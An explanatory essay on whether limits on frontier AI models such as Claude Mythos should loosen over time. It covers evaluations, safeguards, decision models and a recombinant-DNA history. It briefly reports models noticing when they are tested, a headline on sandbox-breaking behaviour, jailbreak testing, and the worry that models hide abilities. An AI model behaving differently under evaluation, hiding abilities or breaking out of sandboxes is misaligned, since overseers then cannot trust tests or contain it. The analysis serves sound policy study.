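# Does the case for restricting early frontier AI systems weaken as they mature and their risks become better understood?

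## What gets restricted, and what it means for a system to mature

Developers of the most capable AI models, and sometimes governments, limit access to a new model when nobody can yet say how dangerous it is. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities. Nine weeks later Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with protections that block dangerous requests. The case for the first limit may have weakened in those nine weeks, or Anthropic may have found another way to address the same risks. Distinguishing these possibilities requires defining some terms.

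A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. All three have since fallen well behind, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and the developer cannot undo the release.

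Most of the worrying abilities are dual use. An answer that helps a security engineer repair a program can also help a criminal break into it, and Anthropic makes the same point about biology. Limiting access therefore nearly always hinders some legitimate users.

### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction is any limit a developer or government sets on who may use a model, what they may use it for, or whether the developer releases it.

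The strictest restriction is not to release a system at all. A developer can choose this alone, and many have written down when they would. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve company policies, of which nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Most of the policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy, or a law, requires stronger protection. OpenAI's policy has two. "High" means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. "Critical" means that a model poses a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development.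 A government with the legal power can also forbid a release, even if the company's policy allows it.

A looser arrangement, usually called trusted access, gives vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. Anthropic did this in April with a model it withheld from the public. *Project Glasswing*, the company's page about its programme for defensive security work, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Their terms limited them to using the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic chose this restriction voluntarily, noting in a footnote that its own safety policy did not require it. Trusted access is often part of a staged release, in which a developer adds users or functions step by step while watching for harm.

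A developer can also release a model to everyone but block some functions with safeguards, which are training the model to refuse, filtering, and monitoring its use. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic released the same underlying model to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. This division remained in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described one model under two names, Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply.

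This kind of blocking works only if it resists jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Before the June release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. A government can demand these safeguards, but developers have to build them. They work poorly for open-weight models, because someone with the parameters can often train the refusals away and can run the model without the filters.

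Finally, a government can decide who may use a model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everybody to comply, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The same month, at the administration's request, OpenAI opened its model GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies get the newest models, but a White House official said that it does not give approvals for releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The government has few resources to support such decisions. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the budget of the federal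 centre that tests new models at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that the government largely trusts the industry to police itself.

### How a test for danger works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. It needs a set of tasks, a measure of success, and a comparison with people or older tools. The comparison shows the uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. Other evaluations let the model work alone and measure its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take.

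One of the biology tests on Mythos Preview illustrates these parts. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Each had 16 hours. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders marked the protocols against a rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, and failing any one would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had also set a threshold for a notable result, which was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the Mythos Preview group.

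The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the group with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, so there was uplift, but it fell well short of the bar. These results call for some caution because the groups were small and the group using an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 5.6 in an earlier trial, better than the Opus 4.6 group. That earlier group had four days to use their hours, while the later groups had three. Someone with a flawless protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which is hard even for experts.

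Evaluators used to sort tests for dangerous capabilities into "rule-in" and "rule-out". A rule-in test can show that a model is dangerous. A rule-out test uses tasks that any dangerous model could do, so a model that fails them lacks the dangerous ability. A model that passes may still be harmless, but the test no longer provides reassurance. This happened with Anthropic's tasks for automated AI research. Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of them, and Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model lacked this ability. That left Anthropic with trends in overall capability, which it called highly noisy, and reports from staff, which it called inherently subjective.

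The limits on Mythos Preview rested on both observed danger and uncertainty. In cybersecurity, Anthropic had seen the model find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and browsers. For known biological weapons, the evidence was mixed. The model beat the expert average on virology questions with images, 0.574 to 0.221, but fell short of the bar in the protocol trial. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the threshold, and applied its strong classifiers anyway. Treating a model as over a threshold because tests cannot rule it out is called precautionary classification. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. It said the model stayed below its risk threshold but, AsiaOne reported, still gave uncertainty about unforeseen risks, especially when users combine the model with other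 tools, as one reason for a phased release.

The distinction affects what later evidence can change. A better test may remove a doubt about biological risk, but it will not remove a demonstrated ability to break into browsers. To lift that kind of limit, a developer needs better protection or a change in conditions outside the model.

### Three things that can mature

"Maturing" can describe one fixed model, a level of capability, or the field's methods, and the case for restriction changes differently for each.

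A fixed model does not become more capable by itself, so its developer should understand it better after months of use. The developer sees which jailbreaks people try, what they misuse the model for and how often the safeguards block harmless work. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to learn these things. But users can get more out of an unchanged model by running it with better software. On a task of speeding up code, Anthropic measured a 190-fold gain for Claude Opus 4.6 with its standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it) and a 427-fold gain with an experimental one. Anthropic equated a 200-fold gain with eight hours of work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold. Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes announcements of Mythos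 5, 5.1 and 5.2, all within about seven months of Mythos Preview, which left little time to gain experience with each model before a stronger one arrived.

A level of capability matures as more models reach it. Each new model at that level adds to what is known about how people use the capability, but also gives them another way to get it. Capabilities can spread quickly. In Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company's ordinary line, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Comparisons between companies are less clear. On another cybersecurity test, Anthropic lists 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

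Methods mature when tests measure danger better and safeguards block it better. This progress can carry over to the next model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Safeguards seem to have improved since. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. The claim that matters for safety, that the protection is equally robust, is also Anthropic's own.

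Testing methods can improve and still fall behind the models they are used on. Testing got harder over the past year because strong models become too capable for the rule-out tests, and some now appear to notice when they are being tested. This evaluation awareness can make a model's behaviour in the test unrepresentative. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

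### Four reasons for easing a limit

A developer or government may loosen a limit because it has learned that the danger was smaller than it feared. Of the four reasons, only this one implies that the original worry was mistaken, or at least exaggerated. For example, in another trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic reported that expert graders judged no plan both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. Similar results from larger groups would support a looser limit for that danger and that model, but they would be much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

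Better safeguards are a different reason to ease restrictions, and the one Anthropic gave for Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient in April. In June it called its new ones "robust enough for a general release", but warned that without them the model could cause serious damage. Its estimate of the danger had not come down. This reason for easing restrictions holds only as long as the safeguards work, and an easy universal jailbreak would restore the original case for restriction.

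Defenders may also have caught up. Anthropic described Project Glasswing as a head start for the people who maintain critical software. If they find and fix the flaws first, a later attacker with the same model has less to exploit. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said in November that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. In the same remarks, quoted by Help Net Security, he added that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Firefox had been catching up with each model in turn, but the next model still found more bugs.

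The remaining reason to ease a limit is that the capability has become available elsewhere. The danger may be as great as ever, but the limit no longer prevents much of it. The marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible without it, has fallen. Whether a company's tests detect this drop depends on their baseline. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools of 2023, and OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, measures it against those of 2021. Against either baseline, a model still shows uplift even when every competitor sells the same capability, so a developer that wants to ease a limit for this reason has to argue for it separately from its test results.

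## The argument for easing limits as knowledge grows, and the objections to it

If a developer restricts a model because nobody knows how dangerous it is, the restriction should presumably loosen as people find out. Step by step, the argument is:

1. When a developer finishes a new frontier model, nobody knows how much harm an open release would do.
2. Some of that harm would be permanent.
3. Holding the model back for a while lets people learn about the harm before it happens.
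4. What they learn reduces the uncertainty.
5. The developer imposed the restriction because of the uncertainty.
6. Therefore the reason for the restriction shrinks as knowledge grows, and the developer should ease it.

The argument for easing limits as knowledge grows holds only if what testers learn is reassuring. If they discover that a model is dangerous, the case for restricting it becomes stronger. The argument also applies only to restrictions based on uncertainty, not to those based on an observed danger, such as Mythos Preview's ability to break into browsers.

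People who accept all this still disagree about how much anyone can learn while a model is restricted, and about whether restriction itself does lasting harm. A small calculation makes these disagreements easier to see.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding how to release a model over two periods. In each period, open release is worth 10 to society and restricted release is worth 4. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case open release causes a one-off, irreversible loss of 150. These numbers are illustrative.

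Releasing the model openly at once yields 20 in benefits minus an expected loss of 15, which leaves 5. Restricting it in both periods yields 8. A third plan is to restrict the model in the first period, for a benefit of 4, while testers find out for certain whether it is dangerous. In the second period, the developer opens the model if it is safe (a 90 per cent chance of 10) and keeps it restricted if it is not (a 10 per cent chance of 4). The expected total is 4 + 9 + 0.4 = 13.4. Waiting yields the most because the developer can act on what the testers find.

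Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 830, or 2.4 per cent, chance of being dangerous, and the plan as a whole yields about 10.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
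| Open release at once | 5 |
| Restriction in both periods | 8 |
| Restriction, then open release if the model passes the imperfect test | 10 |
| Restriction, then open release if the model passes a perfect test | 13.4 |

Passing the test justifies opening the model only if the test catches enough dangerous models. In the second period, open release is worth 10 minus 150 times the remaining chance that the model is dangerous, while restriction is worth 4, so open release is better only if that chance is below 4 per cent. To bring it down from 10 per cent to less than 4, the test has to catch about two thirds of dangerous models. If it catches fewer, the developer should keep the restriction even after a pass.

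The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the starting chance of danger is 30 per cent, a pass on the same test lowers it only to 8.7 per cent, and the limit should stay. Only a test that caught more than about 91 per cent of dangerous models would then justify easing it.

The developer also cannot expect the test to lower its estimate of the danger on average, because a developer that expected this should have lowered its estimate already. In the original example, 170 of the 1,000 models fail, and 80 of those, or 47 per cent, are dangerous. Averaged over passes and failures, the chance of danger is still 10 per cent. The test is useful because it lets the developer treat models that pass differently from models that fail.

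How long the model stays useful also matters. With two periods of benefits left after the test, the acceptable chance of danger doubles to 8 per cent, but a successor may replace a frontier model sooner than that. Each successor's chance of danger starts again at 10 per cent, because only the old model passed the test. Some knowledge may carry over and lower that figure, such as how well the safeguards held, but a jump in capability may raise it. If people can already download an equivalent model, restricting the new one prevents little of the loss.

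### The economics of irreversible choices

The idea that waiting has a value when a choice is permanent comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an area of wilderness that a society can preserve or develop. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the wilderness will be. A society that expects to learn more should place an extra value on preservation, even if it is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value. In the worked example with a perfect test, quasi-option value is 5.4, the amount by which waiting and learning beats restricting throughout.

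Quasi-option value lasts only while there is something left to learn. Once the testers have finished, the choice to keep or lift the limit depends on how dangerous they found the model. If nobody uses the waiting time for study, the quasi-option value is zero from the start. A developer that defends a temporary limit on these grounds therefore needs to be doing the research.

Expecting to learn more about a risk does not always favour caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good that may turn out to be toxic, whose damage depends on total consumption to date. They compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it. The society expecting to learn has a reason to consume more now, because it can cut back later if the news is bad. It also has a reason to consume less now, because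 its later consumption will respond to the news, which leaves it bearing more risk in the future.

Gollier and his colleagues found that a society that expects to learn more should consume less today only if its prudence is more than twice its absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much the society dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how much more it saves when the future becomes riskier. In a standard case, where a single number γ describes risk aversion at every level of consumption c, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition is that γ is below 1. If γ is above 1, the society should consume more today because it expects to learn. Gollier and his colleagues described their conditions for early caution as quite restrictive but plausible.

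The case for waiting is stronger for an open-weight release than for a commercial launch. Publishing a model's parameters resembles developing the wilderness, because nobody can undo it. Selling access through the developer's own servers is closer to consuming the possibly toxic good, where harm may build up with use but the developer can cut off the supply.

### Why adoption might start slowly and speed up

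Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They modeled an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has some chance, µ, of leading to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology is.

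As long as no disaster happens, a planner who sets the pace of adoption becomes more optimistic, and µ falls at a yearly rate of λµ(1 − µ). A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from a disaster, so sectors where the damage would be small switch first. Each halving of µ roughly doubles the damage the planner will accept. Raising that amount from two units to four lets in about twice as many sectors as raising it from one to two. Adoption therefore starts slowly and accelerates once the planner is fairly confident that no disaster is coming.

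To illustrate this, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent and that the average wait for one, if it is coming, is 20 years. They also assume that half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck with the new technology, and that damages would range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth slows adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

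In the model, the case for restraint eventually fades only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves. Companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and Acemoglu and Lensman calculated the tax that would correct this. The tax changes each year at a rate of *g* − λ(1 − µ), where *g* is the technology's growth rate and λ reflects the speed of learning. In the long run it falls to zero only if λ is greater than *g*. In the illustration λ is 5 per cent and *g* is at most 3.8 per cent, so the tax eventually disappears. Frontier models may not meet this condition, since their capabilities have grown much faster than the technology in the illustration.

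If regulators cannot tailor a tax to each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors use the technology and banning it in the others until the risk is low enough. Anthropic's selective blocking in Fable 5 is loosely similar.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge several omissions. Early use might teach people about misuse, or it might increase the risk. Rules that prevent misuse could make faster adoption optimal, which matters a great deal for AI models with good safeguards. Their planner is also risk-neutral, and nobody knows the right parameter values. Their analysis applies less well to frontier AI because it has only one unknown, whether the technology will lead to a disaster, and time gradually resolves it. A new AI model with unfamiliar abilities would raise the question again.

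Supporters of adjusting limits to the evidence can accept tighter limits as well as looser ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Chinese and British researchers, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It then recommends regular reassessment as capabilities change and evidence accumulates.

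### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the technology's harm as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted it. Gans (2024) called this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and asked what changes if people can discover the harm only by using the technology.

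To illustrate Gans' model with made-up numbers, suppose that full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also causes damage of 4 in each period if the system is harmful. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, one period of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so it would not be worthwhile on its own. But in the model, full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is harmless (a 70 per cent chance), society gains another 1 in the second period. If it is harmful, people stop using it. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so society should adopt the system immediately to learn about it.

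This result depends on being able to stop adoption. Gans also found that when adoption can't be reversed, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious. A mildly pessimistic planner should still adopt a little in order to learn more. Staged release and trusted access are ways to do this.

Some evidence suggests that laboratory testing misses problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, gave examples in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. A commercial tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. However, a restricted release may miss problems too. Developers will not learn much about what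 criminals would do with a model by watching companies use it to repair their own software.

Loosening restrictions whenever a developer's own tests look good also gives the developer a reason to want good results. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that scientists and private laboratories are best placed to learn about a technology's harms, but often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report honestly. It proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. A regulator can enforce that limit without believing the laboratory.

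### Months without a disaster

A period without incidents after a release is the easiest evidence of safety to get, but it is weak evidence about rare and very large harms. In the worked example, the model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would cause a visible incident in one month out of five, it would have a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of going six months without one. Six months without an incident should therefore lower the estimate of danger from 10 to 2.8 per cent.

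Suppose instead that a dangerous model would cause a single enormous disaster, with a chance of 1 per cent a year. Even a dangerous model would then have a 99.5 per cent chance of going six months without a disaster, so six such months would lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 10 to 9.95 per cent. Bringing it below 4 per cent would take about 98 years without a disaster. Such a small yearly chance matters only when the loss is huge, but a 1 per cent chance of losing 15,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 150. A year of safe use may therefore be good evidence about everyday fraud but very poor evidence about an engineered pandemic.

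Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more frequent disaster in their illustration, with an average wait of 20 years. Even then, one year without a disaster lowers the 20 per cent estimate only to about 19.2 per cent, and after 20 such years it is still 8.4 per cent.

Months without harm are even weaker evidence if the model was restricted at the time. The people most likely to misuse it may have had no access, so the absence of harm could simply mean the restriction worked. To learn about rare disasters, people have to study their more common precursors, such as failed attempts, near misses, or how much a model helps volunteers with parts of a dangerous task.

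### The view that limits came too early

Some critics think the restrictions should never have existed. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, the policy writer Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the legislature was considering in 2024. He thought the risks it addressed were almost entirely speculative, and that lawmakers could write a better law, probably at the federal level, if they waited for evidence.

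Supporters of the bill thought that waiting would mean acting too late. Ball replied that they had to assume models would jump from doing little harm to enabling catastrophes. They also had to assume the models would be out of control, which could happen if someone published a dangerous model's parameters, a developer guarded a closed model badly, or a malicious group built its own. Finally, they had to assume governments would do nothing during the 6 to 18 months this took. Ball found the sudden jump the most believable of these assumptions. He did not believe governments would do nothing, because they had acted quickly in the pandemic and the US government already has emergency powers over industry.

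Events have supported Ball on the last point. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government was limiting who could use the newest models. His argument also implies that it may not always be "too early" to legislate. Ball wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if clear evidence of catastrophic potential appeared soon, and that it would then be time to legislate. A model that can break into major browsers may be that sort of evidence. In his view, restrictions should be introduced late, in response to demonstrated risk, rather than imposed early and then eased.

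In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) objected that restrictions themselves may be irreversible. He argued that licensing the development of powerful models would leave a few companies with full access and everyone else with only a narrow service. If AI became very powerful, those companies could become more powerful than states, and this might be impossible to undo. He preferred rules on high-risk uses and argued that open access would let many more people find and counter threats.

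This is a serious objection because the worked example assumes that restriction is easy to reverse. If there is instead an even chance that a temporary limit becomes permanent, the value of waiting with a perfect test falls from 13.4 to 10.7, which is still better than the 5 from immediate release. Immediate release would be the better choice only if a permanent limit also did lasting damage worth more than 11.4, which is more than the value of a full period of open release. Howard clearly thinks the damage would be far greater than that. But his argument applies mainly to licensing and control over development, and much less to a company that delays one product for nine weeks.

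Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions for a different reason. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could learn from real roads. Existing regulation already slows adoption in dangerous areas like medicine. On this view, society has time to learn as it goes, and policy should aim to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also warn that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

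Slow adoption is a much better reason to relax about unemployment than about hacking, because their evidence is about legitimate use, and misuse may spread faster. A criminal needs to succeed only once, so he can use a new tool before it is reliable enough for a hospital to redesign its procedures around it. Ball himself observed that the damage from a cyberattack depends on the size and value of the target, not necessarily on the attacker's skill.

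### The view that tests cannot justify easing

Other critics think the available tests cannot support looser limits at all. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety policies of five AI companies, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They wrote as individuals in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI likely to end in disaster.

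Their main point about testing is that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Success at a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but after a failure, someone else may still get a better result with different prompts or further training, and the model may even have hidden the ability. The companies also test only for the dangers they have thought of. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect and allow for those they can't yet detect. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including unknown risks, and to stop if it is too high.

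Suppose that, in the worked example, the test catches 80 per cent of the dangers its designers anticipated, but a quarter of dangerous models are dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. The test then catches only 60 per cent of dangerous models overall. A model that passes still has a 4.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the limit should stay. Nobody knows the true share of unanticipated dangers, so a developer that quotes only its test's success rate on known dangers will tend to be overconfident.

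It is hard to say what evidence would be enough under this position. If a failed attempt never counts against a danger, no amount of testing could justify opening any model, including weak ones that people have used safely for years. Collman and colleagues do not go quite that far, since they point to nuclear power and spaceflight as fields that estimate the chance of catastrophe and act on the estimate. But those fields can draw on physical theories and long records of failure, and an estimate of unknown risks from AI would be closer to a guess. Collman and colleagues think even a guess is better than giving no estimate, because others could then criticise it.

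They also claim that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within minutes or days of release. That now looks too sweeping, because outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release, though one team made some progress towards one.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a separate reason for continuing restraint. He is mainly concerned with people losing control of very advanced AI, and more with limits on development than with limits on access. He argues that developers need time at each stage to make sure the next generation will be safe. Success with one generation does not remove that need, just as the chance of danger returns to 10 per cent in the worked example.

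Carlsmith also considers rivalry, which the worked example leaves out. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the other country is rushing, but if it is waiting, rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk, so you may well prefer to wait. Restraint can therefore be stable if each side expects it from the other, without anyone acting against their own interests.

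Although Carlsmith partly favours tighter limits, he worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He accepts that people may learn things that make restraint the worse option, even while serious risk remains.

How developers use extra time may also matter more than the time itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power between building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In a scenario that assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research cut this to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. Slowing capability research as well, with the same loss to customers, lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. These figures rest on assumed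 risks and on guesses about how well safety research works, and the case for slowing down is stronger when customers can give up more. Slowing down also adds risk, because people spend longer exposed to the dangers of each level of capability.

### Preparing to restrict

The International AI Safety Report, written by a group of scientists chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem behind these disputes the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but those that wait for strong evidence may have no time to respond to a sudden advance.

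In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a way to reduce the dilemma. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate quickly and well. This includes requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, hiring people who can test models, and writing legal definitions that officials can update. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible. They argue that these institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

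This fills a gap in Ball's argument. He expects governments to react within 6 to 18 months of seeing a threat. That may be enough time for a government that already has trained staff and legal powers, but not for one that has to create both. The US government had few resources for testing new models when it began deciding who could use them. In the worked example, preparation means paying for a better test, and raising the test's detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent adds about 1.4 to the value of waiting.

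The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Winter and Bullock's measures include mandatory government testing, which could become a substantial burden if a company had to wait for the results, and Howard would add that powers governments build for emergencies are hard to take away again. Second, preparing to restrict later does not settle what to do with a model that may already be dangerous. If a developer has such a model today and the available test catches only 60 per cent of dangerous models, in the worked example it is still better to keep the model restricted until there is a better test.

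## Two earlier cases of easing: recombinant DNA and GPT-2

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments because nobody could say how dangerous they were. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. Typically, they insert a gene from another species into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. US officials wrote strict rules for this work in 1976 and had relaxed most of them by 1982. In 2019 OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2, an early language model, and released it in full nine months later.

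### From moratorium to guidelines

Worry about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. He intended to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

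By 1973 biologists had an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from almost any source, and participants at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. In July 1974 the Academy's committee, led by Paul Berg, called for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The moratorium was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading.

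In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment, the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume recombinant DNA work with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped launch the moratorium but now wanted it to end without the detailed restrictions others proposed.

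The organisers expected the restrictions to change. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* credits Asilomar with the principle that researchers should match containment to the estimated risk, using rough intuition at first and better estimates as knowledge grew. However, many of the experiments that could supply this knowledge were themselves suspected of being dangerous. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the rules severely limited experiments and so "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

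NIH issued its guidelines in mid-1976, and they were binding on institutions that received its money for this research. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 added, among other things, a constant inward flow of air through the whole laboratory.
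- P4 required airtight cabinets that scientists worked in through glove ports.

The guidelines also defined three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using *E. coli* K-12, a harmless strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the new DNA. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and give NIH data on how well the weakened strain survived. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set a combination of physical and biological containment for the others.

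The NIH rules did not cover private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Some towns acted on their own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board's members, who included a nurse and a former mayor who sold heating oil, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

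### What the biologists learned

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether the bacterial strain K-12 could become dangerous. According to Talbot, they agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Their conclusion addressed the most frightening possibility, an epidemic started by an escaped laboratory bacterium.

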